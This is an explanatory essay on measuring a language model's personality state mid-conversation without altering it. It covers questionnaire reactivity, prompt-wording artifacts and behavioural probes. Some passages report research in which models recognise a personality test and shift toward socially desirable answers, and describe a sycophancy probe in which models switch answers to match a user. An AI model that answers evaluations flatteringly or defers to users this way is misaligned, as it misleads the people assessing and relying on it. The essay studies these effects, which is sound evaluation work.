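# Measuring a language model's personality during a conversation without changing it

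## What a model's personality state is, and how a question can change it

Developers train assistants built on large language models to write with a recognisable character, which is typically polite, even-tempered and willing to correct a user's factual errors. That character can shift during a conversation. Researchers have tried to measure the shift as it happens using personality questionnaires, behavioural tests, ratings by outside readers, and readings of the numbers the model computes internally. Several of these methods add text to the conversation, and the added text can shift the character again.

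Suppose an assistant has spent thirty turns talking with someone about the end of a marriage (a turn is one message from the user and the reply to it). Its replies have grown warmer, as can happen in emotional conversations, and it has stopped questioning the user's account of who was at fault. An evaluator who wants to know whether the assistant is still its usual self could ask it to rate, from 1 to 5, how considerate and kind it is. Asking this makes reply 31 a digit instead of a few sentences of comfort or advice, and the assistant then writes every later reply with a personality test in the transcript. The evaluator learns how the assistant answers a test item at that point in the conversation, but not what reply 31 would otherwise have been like.

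### How a transcript becomes a reply

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again, repeating this until the reply is complete. Training sets the model's weights, the numerical parameters used in this computation, and an ordinary conversation does not change them. Any difference in character between reply 1 and reply 31 therefore has to come from the text the model is processing. That text begins with the system prompt, which contains instructions from the operator that users usually do not see, followed by every message and reply so far. Anything an evaluator types also becomes part of this text.

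*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026), a philosophical paper about which part of a language model could count as a mind, describes how such a model works. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vector through a stack of layers that each revise it. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into probabilities for the next token. These vectors are the model's activations. Certain directions in the space of activations correspond to features of the text, such as "plays basketball", and a vector's position along a direction shows how strongly the feature is present at a given token. Researchers have also looked for directions that correspond to character traits.

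Information also travels from earlier tokens to later ones, through attention. For each token, at each layer, the model computes keys, which index the information there, and values, which hold it. When the model processes a later token, it forms a query, compares it with all the earlier keys, and mixes in the values whose keys match best. For Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, Beckmann and Butlin count 64,000 separate links feeding the prediction at the 101st token (8 heads × 80 layers × 100 earlier positions), each carrying 128 numbers.

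A token's keys and values depend only on that token and the ones before it, so the software can cache them instead of recomputing them at every step. The reply still depends on the whole transcript. A question asked after turn thirty does not change the cached keys and values of the first thirty turns, so an evaluator can restore the earlier conversation by removing the question and its answer from both the transcript and the cache. If the question stays in, its keys and values remain in the cache and can affect every later token.

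### Trait, state and persona

Psychologists commonly describe human personality with five broad traits, called the Big Five. *Does Intraindividual Variability of Personality States Improve Perspective Taking?* lists them as openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and emotional stability. Many questionnaires score the last one in reverse and call it neuroticism. A trait is a pattern that is fairly stable over time. A personality state has the same content as a trait but covers a shorter period. For example, someone who sits silent through a funeral is in an introverted state, even if they are usually very extraverted.

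People's personality states vary a great deal from moment to moment. *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* gives intraclass correlations of .18 to .33 for Big Five states, so only about a fifth to a third of the variation in momentary scores comes from differences between people. The rest is variation within the same person and measurement error. *How Individual Differences in Empathy Predict Moments of Empathy in Everyday Life* reports that a single rating of how extraverted someone feels correlates at only .21 with that person's trait score. Averages over many moments are closer to trait scores, but Columbus and Strandsbjerg's review of recent research, *Personality states*, still finds significant differences between the two. We shouldn't expect these figures to hold for language models, but the distinction between states and traits still applies. An assistant's questionnaire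 score in a fresh chat therefore cannot substitute for measuring its state thirty turns into a conversation about a divorce.

A persona is the character that a model is currently writing as. Beckmann and Butlin distinguish it from the model, which is the fixed function defined by the architecture and weights, and from what they call the virtual instance, which is the model as it runs in one conversation. Training and the system prompt set up a default persona, usually a helpful assistant, and a user can ask for a different one, such as a surly ship's captain. A model's personality state can change while its persona stays the same. The assistant in the marriage conversation, for example, may keep its name, manner and stated purpose while its agreeableness rises turn by turn. Different personas can also have the same level of a trait, and the captain may be as conscientious as the assistant.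 A personality state belongs to a model in one conversation, so a popular model is in many different states at once.

### A working definition

The personality state at turn *t* is the expected trait score of the model's next reply, averaged over the user messages likely to come next. In symbols:

S(t) = Σ p(u) · T(u)

The sum is over possible next messages *u*. The weight p(u) is the probability that the user sends *u*, given the conversation up to turn *t*, and T(u) is the average trait score of the replies the model would write to *u*. T(u) is an average because the choice of tokens is partly random, so two replies to the same message can differ. A person or another model reads each reply and scores it.

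Suppose an outside reader scores the agreeableness of the model's replies from 0 to 10. After turn thirty, the user might go on with the story (probability 0.6, average score 8), ask something practical about lawyers (probability 0.3, average score 5), or say goodnight (probability 0.1, average score 7). The state is the probability-weighted average of these scores, 4.8 + 1.5 + 0.7 = 7.0.

A test question is also a possible next message, but in a conversation about a marriage its probability is close to zero, so the single reply an evaluator gets by asking it has almost no weight in the average. A self-report, meaning any answer in which the model describes or rates itself, is even further from the definition, because the evaluator records the digit in the reply instead of scoring the reply for agreeableness. Test answers can still be useful. They may well rise and fall with S(t) across many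 conversations, but somebody has to show that they do.

This definition has its own drawbacks. The evaluator has to supply the likely next messages, either from logs of similar conversations or from a second model that plays the user, and the state depends somewhat on this choice. An average also hides rare events. A model that is kind in ninety-nine replies and cruel in one scores nearly the same as a model that is kind in all hundred, so an evaluator worried about the cruel reply needs the spread of scores as well as the mean. Finally, because the definition concerns what the model writes, a reading of its activations measures the personality state only to the extent that it predicts the coming replies.

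### Carry-over and displacement

Carry-over is the effect that a question and its answer have on later turns when they stay in the conversation. Suppose an evaluator asks the assistant to rate its own kindness, and it answers 5 out of 5. At turn 32 the user writes, "So you agree that I did nothing wrong." Without the earlier question, the assistant might have disagreed mildly, but a softer reply fits best with the rating now in the transcript. If the evaluator asks for a rating again at turn 40, the answer will partly be a result of having asked before.

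Displacement is the change that a question makes to the model's internal state at the moment someone asks it. It can happen even if the question never enters the user's conversation. In a side-channel query, the evaluator copies the transcript, asks the question in the copy, records the digit and discards the copy. The user's conversation continues unchanged, so there is no carry-over. But the digit came from activations computed directly after a rating question, in a passage that looks like a survey, and those may be quite unlike the activations that follow another message about the marriage. *Don't Ask* (Martorell and Bianchi, 2026) used side-channel queries on eight models and found that the questions still shifted the models' internal readings of states such as wellbeing and focus, by a median of about three standard deviations.

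The harm from displacement depends on whether it is uniform. If a question raised the agreeableness reading by the same amount in every conversation, an evaluator could subtract that amount or just compare conversations with each other. A shift that varies unpredictably between conversations is much worse, because the answer is then no longer related to the state before the question, and no correction can restore that relationship.

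### Scores, reliability and validity

Evaluators who ask a model about its character mostly use an inventory, a standard questionnaire of many short items written for people, such as the Big Five Inventory. Each item is a statement or an adjective, and the respondent picks one answer from a small ordered set, typically running from "disagree strongly" to "agree strongly" (the Likert format). The researcher numbers the answers, reverses the scores of negatively worded items, and averages the items that belong to the same trait. A single answer has to summarize behavior that may vary by situation. *Measuring the variability of personality traits with interval responses* gives the example of the adjective "sociable", for which a person who is reserved at work and lively at home must choose a compromise answer. An item is similarly ambiguous for a model thirty turns into a conversation, because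 the wording rarely makes clear whether it concerns this conversation or the assistant in general. Martorell and Bianchi include "right now" in their questions to make this clear.

Reliability is the degree to which a measure gives the same result when nothing relevant has changed. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027), a review for psychologists who work with language models, distinguishes several forms. Test-retest reliability is agreement between results from the same instrument on two occasions. Parallel-forms reliability is agreement between results from differently worded prompts with the same meaning. Internal consistency is the degree to which answers to items for the same trait correlate.

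Retesting is in one respect easier with a model than with a person, because an evaluator can put the same question to many copies of the same transcript, and any differences between the answers come almost entirely from the random choice of tokens. A difference between scores at turn 10 and turn 30 is harder to interpret, because the test may be unreliable or the character may have changed. *Intensive, Repeated Self-Report Measures* (Stone, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in studies that question people many times over days or weeks. People's feelings may have changed, or only the way they report them, and nobody can tell which without an objective measure. The paper also describes research on an anxiety questionnaire in which respondents came to apply a stricter standard for "anxious" within a single sitting. An evaluator who gives a whole inventory in one conversation,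 item by item, should expect something similar, since each answer becomes context for the next.

High reliability doesn't show that a test is measuring separate traits. A model that picks "agree" for every flattering item is perfectly consistent. Lin warns that training a model towards agreeable and socially desirable answers can make its responses to different items so similar that the usual coefficient of internal consistency looks excellent, even though the separate traits have collapsed into one general tendency to give nice answers.

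Validity is how well a measure reflects what it is meant to measure. Construct validity is the accumulated evidence for reading a score as a sign of some underlying attribute. On one strict account that Lin discusses, it requires that the attribute exists in the system and that changes in the attribute cause changes in the score. Decades of evidence from human respondents do not settle either point for a language model, and the same score could mean something different for a model than for a person. The text of well-known inventories is also widely available online, so a model may have been trained on the items and may be reproducing the text that usually accompanies them.

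Predictive validity is the part of this evidence that matters most partway through a dialogue. A score has predictive validity if it forecasts what it should. Lin gives the example of a model that scores high on conscientiousness items but shows no matching pattern in the accuracy or punctuality of its work. For a personality state, the check is fairly direct. A score taken at turn thirty should predict the trait scores of the replies that follow in the original conversation better than the model's ordinary average does. A measure that only reproduced the model's usual character would look accurate in most conversations but fail in those where the personality had drifted.

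### How psychologists met the same problem

In their 1963 methods text *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research*, Campbell and Stanley call a measure reactive when testing itself prompts change in the people tested. In their examples, the weigh-in at the start of a weight-control study may set people losing weight before any therapy begins, and a microphone on the desk may alter how a group talks. People who take an intelligence test a second time gain three to five points on average, with no teaching in between.

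Carry-over from questions to later behaviour seems to be small in people. *Bias due to MEasurement Reactions In Trials to improve health (MERIT)* reports that interviewing people about whether they intend to vote changes how likely they are to vote. But *Asking questions changes health-related behavior* (Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2020) pooled 43 randomised comparisons with about 104,000 participants and found that asking questions shifted later behaviour by only 0.06 of a standard deviation. The trials with a protocol registered in advance showed no effect. These results are a poor guide to the size of carry-over in a language model, because people forget a questionnaire within days, whereas a question left in a transcript stays there word for word.

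The closest human parallel to displacement is in *The Effects of Measuring Emotion* (Kassam and Mendes, 2013). Participants counted backwards in sevens or thirteens from five-digit numbers. In two of the three conditions, an evaluator told them over an intercom that they were doing badly. The evaluator was irritable and incompetent in one condition, to cause anger, and warm in the other, to cause shame. In the third condition, participants worked alone with a computer. Half of the participants filled in questionnaires about their feelings before and after the task. The other half answered the same number of questions about their use of technology, so they were interrupted too but didn't have to attend to their emotions. Sensors recorded heart activity and circulation throughout, so the researchers could observe emotional responses without asking about them.

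Among the angered participants, the amount of blood the heart pumped per minute rose only a fifth as much in those who had reported their feelings as in those who had not. Resistance in the blood vessels rose in those who had reported and fell in those who had not. Reporting made no difference to these measures under shame or in the neutral condition. The angered groups had only 17 and 18 members, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. Coders who watched silent videos of the participants saw no effect of reporting. The questions had changed the body's response but left visible behaviour much the same, which is a reason to check internal readings and outward behaviour separately in a model as well.

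Respondents also pick up from a question what the questioner is looking for. Orne (1962), in *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*, called all the cues that convey an experiment's hypothesis to its subjects "demand characteristics". When an experimenter asked acquaintances to do five push-ups as a favour, they asked why, while people who had agreed to take part in an experiment asked where. Other subjects spent hours adding up rows of random digits and tearing each finished sheet into at least thirty-two pieces, and said afterwards that it must have been a test of endurance. These were informal trials with three or four people each. From them, and from more formal work on hypnosis, Orne concluded that subjects try to be good subjects, largely without knowing it, and that giving the same test twice is enough to signal that some change is expected. Giving a model a personality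 inventory at turn 10 and again at turn 30 of a conversation about a divorce is the same kind of cue.

One response is to measure without asking questions. In 1966 Webb, Campbell, Schwartz and Sechrest collected unobtrusive measures, such as wear on a floor or on the pages of a book, which need no cooperation from the respondent and "do not themselves contaminate the response" (quoted in *Unobtrusive measures for media research*, Araujo and Neijens, 2021). *Does measuring people change them?* (French and Sutton, 2011) describes a later example, in which electronic sensors on the soap dispensers at a motorway service station showed how well different messages about hand-washing worked. Webb and colleagues also warned about role selection, in which a result is less valid the further a participant's role in the study departs from their usual one. An assistant that was consoling a user and now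 has to fill in a form has changed roles in much the same way.

The equivalent for a model is to score the replies it was going to write anyway. This avoids the effects of questioning, but the scores are hard to interpret. Araujo and Neijens point to studies that counted words like "I", "me" and "mine" and variously treated the count as a measure of Machiavellianism, narcissism or self-confidence. Similarly, warm wording at turn thirty might mean that the model's agreeableness has risen, or only that it is replying sensibly to someone in distress.

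The other response is to keep asking questions and measure their effect. Richard Solomon's 1949 design, as Campbell and Stanley describe it, randomly assigns people to four groups, two of which take a test at the start. One group from each pair then receives the treatment under study, and everyone takes a final test. Comparing the final scores of people who took the first test with those of people who didn't gives the effect of testing. Comparing all four group averages shows whether the first test changed how strongly the treatment worked.

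The design is easy to apply to a model because an evaluator can make any number of identical copies of a transcript, which removes the chance differences found between groups of people. Half of the copies get an inventory at turn ten and half do not. Half of each group then goes through twenty emotional turns while the other half discusses something neutral, and an outside reader scores the replies at the end. The carry-over is the difference in scores between the copies that got the inventory and those that did not. If the final measurement is a question, however, every copy receives it, so the comparison cannot measure the shift that question causes. The evaluator would also need a reading from before the question, which Martorell and Bianchi took from the activations.

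## How wording and framing change questionnaire scores

A model's score on a personality inventory depends partly on details of the prompt, such as whether the answer options are digits or letters. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a systematic review, reports that the same model may show different traits across conversation topics and system instructions. Those differences may come partly from real changes in character and partly from how researchers asked the questions. Most of the experiments that separate the two used fresh chats containing only the questionnaire, so they show how much error there is before a long conversation adds any.

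### From an item to a trait score

A prompt for one item contains an instruction, the item and the answer options. Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2025) used a typical prompt in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*. They told the model that it was taking part in a psychological evaluation, asked for a single digit from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) with no explanation, and then gave a statement such as "Is talkative".

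An evaluator can let the model write its reply and record the digit, repeating this to see how much the digit varies, or can read the probabilities the model computes for the option tokens at the point where the answer should appear. Suppose these are 0.1 for "3", 0.6 for "4" and 0.3 for "5". The expected answer is 0.3 + 2.4 + 1.5 = 4.2, whereas a single sampled reply would most likely be 4 and would not show the rest of the distribution. Tokens that are not options usually receive some probability too, so the evaluator has to rescale the option probabilities to sum to 1. Some companies do not release these probabilities, so sampling is the only way to test their models.

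Some items are reverse-keyed, meaning that agreement counts against the trait. "Tends to be quiet" and "Is reserved" are reverse-keyed items for extraversion, so on a five-point scale the evaluator replaces each answer with 6 minus the answer. A model that answers 4 to "Is talkative", 5 to "Is full of energy", 2 to "Tends to be quiet" and 3 to "Is reserved" gets 4, 5, 4 and 3, an average of 4.0. A model that answers 4 to everything gets 4, 4, 2 and 2, an average of 3.0, so its habit of agreeing cancels out. If none of the four items were reverse-keyed, that model would score 4.0 and look like a consistent extravert.

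Scores also depend a good deal on whether evaluators present the items all together, one per turn in a single conversation, or each in a new chat.

### Evidence that the scores mean something

The best-known positive result comes from *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023), whose peer-reviewed version appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025 as *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*. The researchers gave two Big Five inventories, of 300 and 44 items, to 18 models ranging from Google's PaLM to GPT-4o, all of them now old. Reliability and validity are usually calculated across many respondents, and a model is only one, so the researchers simulated 1,250 respondents per model by combining 50 short biographies with five instructions and five ways of presenting the options. They gave the model each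 item separately, so no answer could affect another.

Internal consistency depended heavily on training. It is usually measured with Cronbach's alpha, where 1 is perfect consistency. Alpha ranged from −0.55 to 0.67 for the 62-billion-parameter PaLM without instruction tuning (further training on following instructions), and averaged in the mid to high 0.90s for the tuned versions of the same size. The two inventories' scores for the same trait correlated at only 0.05 in the untuned model, but at 0.87 in the standard tuned one. Among tuned PaLM models, this correlation rose with size, from 0.69 at 8 billion parameters to 0.90 at 540 billion. GPT-4o also reached 0.90. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) counts 8 of the 18 models as having high reliability and validity.

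The traits were less distinct than these figures suggest. A good agreeableness scale should correlate strongly with another agreeableness scale and only weakly with scales for other traits. For GPT-4o, the average gap between these two kinds of correlation was 0.48, so scales for different traits still correlated at about 0.4. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the gap was 0.28, and scales for different traits correlated at almost 0.6. This fits Lin's warning that separate traits partly collapse into one tendency to give nice answers.

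Serapio-García and colleagues also had four models write social media posts as characters with assigned trait levels. Software then rated the personality in the posts, and these ratings correlated at 0.67 with the questionnaire scores, compared with 0.38 in earlier research on people. But the prompts for both tasks included the description that set the character's trait levels, so the correlation shows that a model can follow the same description when it fills in a questionnaire and when it writes a post. The result may not carry over to an ordinary conversation, where the assistant has no such description to follow.

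*Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) makes the more general objection that a test developed on people may not measure the same thing in a model, however consistent the answers. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) tested 56 instruction-tuned models and concluded that response bias drives the answers more than any trait does, which is a reason to take this objection seriously. An instrument's apparent reliability depended almost entirely on the proportion of its items for which the trait and the bias pushed the answer in opposite directions. For example, reversing half of the items removes the apparent consistency of the model that answers 4 to everything.

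Both results can be right, because a model may follow a described character closely and still have few traits of its own that an inventory can detect.

### Reordering and rephrasing the items

Tosato and colleagues tested how much answers change when nothing relevant has changed. In the version published in 2026, they collected more than two million responses, mostly from open models of 1 billion to 671 billion parameters. They used the 44-item Big Five Inventory and the Short Dark Triad, a 27-item questionnaire on manipulativeness, narcissism and callousness. They asked one item per turn, kept the earlier items and answers in the conversation, and repeated the whole procedure in 250 different orders. In most experiments the software always picked the most likely token, so differences between runs came from the order of the items, not chance.

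Larger models gave steadier answers, but even those above 400 billion parameters had standard deviations of more than 0.3 for individual items on the five-point scale. That is roughly the spread of ten answers when nine are 4 and one is 5. Averaging across the items for a trait would reduce this variation if the errors were independent, but that is doubtful when each answer stays in the conversation and can influence the next. The paper concludes that current models may lack the architectural foundations for consistent behaviour. A standard deviation of 0.3 seems to me too small to support such a broad claim, but it is easily large enough to hide a small change between turn 10 and turn 30.

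The large models' steadiness may also be partly a ceiling effect, because their scores lie closer to the ends of the scale, where answers have less room to vary.

Rewording had a similar effect. Another model wrote 100 paraphrases of each item, and two of the researchers checked them. In the four models with at least 50 billion parameters, paraphrasing produced more variability than reordering alone. The researchers also replaced items that make little sense for a language model, such as changing "Is depressed, blue" to "Focuses on negative aspects", but answers to the adapted questionnaires varied about as much as before.

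When the models reasoned in writing before answering, their answers varied more, but perplexity generally fell. Perplexity here is 1 divided by the probability of the chosen answer, so a low value means that the model gave its answer a high probability. Tosato and colleagues suggest that a model writes a different justification on each run. Each justification makes one answer almost certain, but that answer may change from run to run. An evaluator who reads token probabilities after a single stretch of reasoning will therefore underestimate the uncertainty, and needs to sample the reasoning many times.

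Keeping earlier items in the conversation, rather than asking each item in a new chat, made answers much more variable in the 19 models below 50 billion parameters and less variable in the four larger ones. The larger models' answers may have been more consistent because earlier items influenced later answers, so this consistency does not necessarily mean the answers were more accurate.

Noise also depended on the persona. Answers varied less than the ordinary assistant's when the prompt described a Buddhist monk, and more when it described a person with schizophrenia. If a conversation changes a model's persona, it may change the test's precision as well as its score.

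### Comparing the prompt with the persona

A standard deviation does not show whether wording effects are large compared with the differences an inventory is supposed to detect. In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) measured both in the same experiment. For five personas, they wrote or collected five versions of each of four parts of the prompt: the persona description, the task instruction, the item and the option symbols (1–5, I–V, A–E, a–e or x1–x5). Combining these gives 625 prompts for each persona and item, which should all produce the same answer. They ran the prompts on 13 open models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and recorded the probability each model assigned to each option.

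To compare two sets of probabilities, they used the 1-Wasserstein distance. This is the smallest possible total, when turning one set into the other, of each amount of probability moved multiplied by the number of steps it moves. Suppose a model gives probability 0.6 to "agree" and 0.4 to "strongly agree" when the options are labelled with digits. When they are labelled with letters, it gives 0.2 to "neutral", 0.6 to "agree" and 0.2 to "strongly agree". Turning the first set into the second means moving 0.2 from "strongly agree" to "agree" and 0.2 from "agree" to "neutral", each by one step, so the distance is 0.4. Moving probability from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree" would count four times as much as moving the same amount to "agree", which suits an ordered scale.

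On the Big Five Inventory, switching between two equivalent prompts moved the answer by an average of 0.5 to 0.82 steps for twelve of the models and 1.05 steps for the smallest. These shifts tended to be smaller in larger models in the Llama and Qwen families, but not in the Ministral and Gemma families. In most models, changing the instruction or the option symbols had a larger effect than paraphrasing the persona or the item.

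The researchers then calculated how much of the variation each part of the prompt explained. For one item there are N = 3,125 prompts, counting all five personas. The total variation is the sum of the squared distances between all pairs of prompts, divided by N:

SS(total) = (1/N) · Σ d²

To see how much the instruction matters, they divided the prompts into five groups that share an instruction, calculated the same quantity inside each group and added up the results to get SS(within). If the instruction has a strong effect, prompts that share one will produce similar answers, and SS(within) will be much smaller than the total. The share that the instruction explains is

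R² = (SS(total) − SS(within)) / SS(total)

They repeated this for the other parts and for the persona. The artifact share is the sum of R² for the four parts that shouldn't matter, divided by that sum plus R² for the persona. For example, if R² were 0.15 for the instruction, 0.10 for the symbols, 0.03 for the item wording, 0.02 for the persona wording and 0.20 for the persona, the artifact share would be 0.30 / 0.50, or 60%. The calculation leaves out the other half of the total variation, which comes from combinations of parts.

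In most models, the artifact share exceeded 50% for most items. The persona had more influence in larger models, but the artifact share was still above 50% for some items at 14 billion parameters.

These figures probably overstate the problem for someone evaluating a current assistant, partly because the models were small. The personas were also short sketches, unrelated to many of the questionnaire items. One is a 28-year-old who likes street photography and yoga and puts off financial reviews, which is little help in predicting whether she starts quarrels. Personas with more sharply different traits would have explained more of the variation. The instructions were not quite equivalent either, since one mentions a psychological evaluation, another a personality assessment, and others neither. Experiments on socially desirable answering show that disclosing a test's purpose can itself change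 the answers.

### Two prompts and two languages

Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, studied nine newer commercial models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2. They gave each model seven questionnaires with 157 items in total, five times in Chinese and five times in English, sending each item as a separate request. They then repeated everything with a slightly different prompt, which changed "You are now completing" to "Please complete the following" and "decide how accurately it describes you" to "indicate how accurately".

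Repeated runs of the same prompt agreed closely for most models. A classifier given only the questionnaire answers identified which of the nine models had produced them about 81–83% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Classifiers trained on answers in one language and tested on the other still reached 73–78%. The answers therefore contain something stable and specific to each model, but it could be a response bias rather than a trait.

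Changing the prompt had little effect on the scores of the two GPT-5.4 models. It affected other models' scores more, sometimes in only one of the languages. The changes in scores may be partly due to model updates, since the researchers used the first prompt in April 2026 and the second in June.

The study's prompt also let models decline an item by answering "N/A" if it had no stable equivalent in an AI system. After up to five attempts per item, 13% of items had no valid answer. The rate ranged from 2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 38% for DeepSeek-V3.2, and it was higher in English (17%) than in Chinese (9%). It also varied by topic, at 27% for items on emotional stability and less than 4% for items on dominance or sadistic impulses. Because the researchers kept the first valid answer from any attempt, these figures understate how often the models initially declined.

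Missing answers are a particular problem when measurements are repeated. Shao and colleagues followed the common practice of averaging only the items the model had answered. If an assistant answers eight emotional-stability items at turn 10 and only five at turn 30, its score can change even if it gave the same answer to every item it answered both times.

### Answering to look good

People tend to describe themselves as better than they are on personality questionnaires, especially when they think someone will judge them. Psychologists call this socially desirable responding. Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) found something similar in models in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*. They varied how many items of a 100-item Big Five questionnaire they put into one prompt, and used a new chat for each batch.

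When GPT-4 received 20 questionnaire items at a time instead of one, its agreeableness score rose from 3.64 to 4.41 and its neuroticism score fell from 2.87 to 2.02. All five traits moved in the direction generally considered desirable, by an average of 1.2 standard deviations of human scores. Every model tested shifted this way to some degree, and bigger and newer models shifted more. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so current models may shift by different amounts.

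The researchers think the models' scores shift towards the desirable end because the models infer from the items that they are taking a personality test. Given five random items and asked where they came from, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified a personality survey more than 90% of the time, and GPT-3.5 did so 45% of the time. A model answering 20 items together may also make its later answers consistent with its earlier ones. But GPT-4's scores also shifted when the researchers gave it a single item, with no earlier answers to match, and told it that this was a Big Five survey. The effect was about as large as that of showing it five items at once. This supports the idea that recognising the test is at least part of the cause. It doesn't require anything like a human wish to impress, because the text models learn from may contain flattering answers to personality tests.

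Paraphrasing the items, reordering them and changing the randomness of sampling left the shift about the same. Reversing the wording of every item reduced it from 1.22 to 0.54 standard deviations, so a habit of agreeing cannot explain all of it.

When an evaluator gives an inventory inside a conversation, the score may rise simply because the test is getting longer. The assistant might mistake the first item for an odd question from the user, but by the fifth it has enough text to identify the test, so its later answers are not comparable with its first.

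Asking a model to compare equally desirable statements can reduce its tendency to choose flattering answers. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, built a questionnaire of 30 pairs of statements that are about equally desirable but concern different traits. One pair is "Respect others" (agreeableness) and "Remain calm under pressure" (low neuroticism). Another pairs two unflattering statements, "Have a sharp tongue" and "Retreat from others". The model indicates on a seven-point scale which statement describes it better, so it cannot endorse every flattering statement. To match the statements, the researchers had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rate the desirability of each from 1 to 9. Ratings within a pair differed by at most 0.18. The two models' ratings of 100 trait words correlated at 0.95 with people's ratings.

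Scoring such pairs takes some care. If the evaluator just counts how often each trait wins, the total is the same for every respondent, and one trait can rise only if another falls. Okada and colleagues instead used a statistical model in which each statement has a strength that depends on the respondent's level of the trait, and the answer depends on the difference between the two strengths:

η = (μ(right) − μ(left)) / √2

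Here μ is the strength of a statement, and a higher η makes a stronger preference for the right-hand statement more likely. Fitting this model to all the answers estimates each trait on a scale that allows comparison between respondents.

They then had nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic play 50 characters with known trait levels. Each character answered the paired questionnaire and an ordinary one with the same 60 statements, once when told to be honest and once when told to make a really good impression. Across the nine models and five traits, the instruction to impress shifted scores significantly in all 45 comparisons on the ordinary questionnaire and in 4 of 45 on the paired one.

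The paired format recovered the characters' assigned trait levels less well, although the correlations mostly stayed at 0.5 or above. Part of that loss may come from having 30 answers instead of 60. The experiment had models fake their answers on instruction while playing assigned characters, and it did not test whether the format removes the milder, unprompted shift that Salecha and colleagues found in a model answering as itself. During a conversation, pairs can reveal that an assistant has become more agreeable relative to its other traits, but they are poorly suited to detecting a rise in all its desirable traits at once, because both statements in a pair would become more accurate.

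### What averaging over wordings can remove

Given the evidence on wording, researchers who use inventories can reasonably reply that a model should be judged by many prompts, just as psychologists judge a person by many items. If different wordings shift scores in different directions, averaging over many of them should recover a stable tendency. Schwager and colleagues propose averaging over all 625 of their prompts, though they have not tested whether this makes the scores more accurate.

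The argument is easier to assess with the score from one prompt split into four parts:

score = T + B + W + e

T is the model's tendency on the trait, B is a bias common to every wording of the questionnaire, W is the effect of a particular wording, and e is the effect of random token sampling. Averaging scores across wordings reduces W and e. If scores from equivalent wordings have a standard deviation of 0.5, the average of 25 independent wordings has a standard error of 0.5 / √25 = 0.1.

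However, the wordings have to be independent, and many prompts can share the same wording. The 625 prompts contain only five different instructions. If the instruction alone shifts scores with a standard deviation of 0.5, the average has a standard error of at least 0.5 / √5, or about 0.22, no matter how many paraphrases of the items are used. Instructions and option symbols had the largest effects in most of the models, so an evaluator gains more from writing new instructions than from rewording items.

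Averaging over paraphrases does not reduce the systematic bias, B. Salecha and colleagues found about the same shift towards desirable answers with paraphrased items as with the originals, so an evaluator who averages over a thousand paraphrases will get a very precise estimate of the true score plus the bias, T + B. Reducing B requires redesigning the test. Balancing ordinary and reverse-keyed items cancels a tendency to agree with items regardless of their content, and having the model choose between statements matched for desirability reduces the advantage of flattering answers.

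A constant bias B would not affect measurements of change, because it would cancel when an evaluator used the same set of wordings at turns 10 and 30 and subtracted one average from the other. But B may not be constant. A questionnaire item looks more out of place after thirty turns about a divorce than after a few turns of small talk, and the model may respond to that contrast as well as to the item. None of these experiments measured how the bias changes over a conversation. Averaging over 25 wordings also means asking 25 questions, which in practice requires side-channel queries.

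## Behavioural tests, and how well questionnaires predict them

Averaging over many wordings can make a questionnaire score precise, but it cannot show whether the score predicts how the model will behave. To check that, an evaluator needs a second measurement that does not rely on the model's description of itself. One option is a behavioural probe, in which the evaluator gives the model a task or situation and scores what it does.

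### Tasks borrowed from psychology

*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) adapted several laboratory tasks for language models. Many of the same researchers used the tasks again in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026).

The Columbia Card Task measures risk-taking. In each of 20 rounds, the prompt gives the points each card earns, the number of loss cards among the 32 cards, and the penalty for hitting one. The model replies with the number of cards to flip. Hitting a loss card cancels the round's gains and subtracts the penalty. The score is the average number of cards flipped. For example, if each card earns 15 points, two cards are loss cards, and the penalty is 75, flipping seven cards gives the best expected result, about 34 points, while flipping 19 loses about 18 points on average. A high score can therefore reflect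 risk-taking or bad arithmetic.

The conformity task is based on Solomon Asch's experiments, in which one person faced a group that all gave the same wrong answer. The version for models replaces the group with a single user. The model answers 52 moral dilemmas with yes or no, then is given each one again with a user stating the opposite of its first answer. The score is the share of answers it switches, which researchers treat as a measure of sycophancy, the tendency to side with the user. The dilemmas have no objectively right answer, so switching is not always a mistake. Some switches may also be random, and the task can't show how many because it never repeats a dilemma without the user's opinion.

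These studies define honesty as giving accurate and steady confidence judgements. The model answers 30 factual questions in one word each and rates its confidence in each answer from 0 to 10. It then sees its answer and rates its confidence again. One score is the change between the two ratings. Another is the Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. For a confidence of 9 out of 10, the squared gap is 0.81 if the answer is wrong and 0.01 if it is right. This probe is partly a self-report, although the model rates its knowledge rather than its character.

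People taking an implicit-association test sort words as fast as they can, and their speed shows which pairings come easily to them. A model has no comparable reaction time, so it instead gets a list of words such as "joy" and "hostile" and has to label each with one of two group names, such as "Black" or "White". The score runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no preference.

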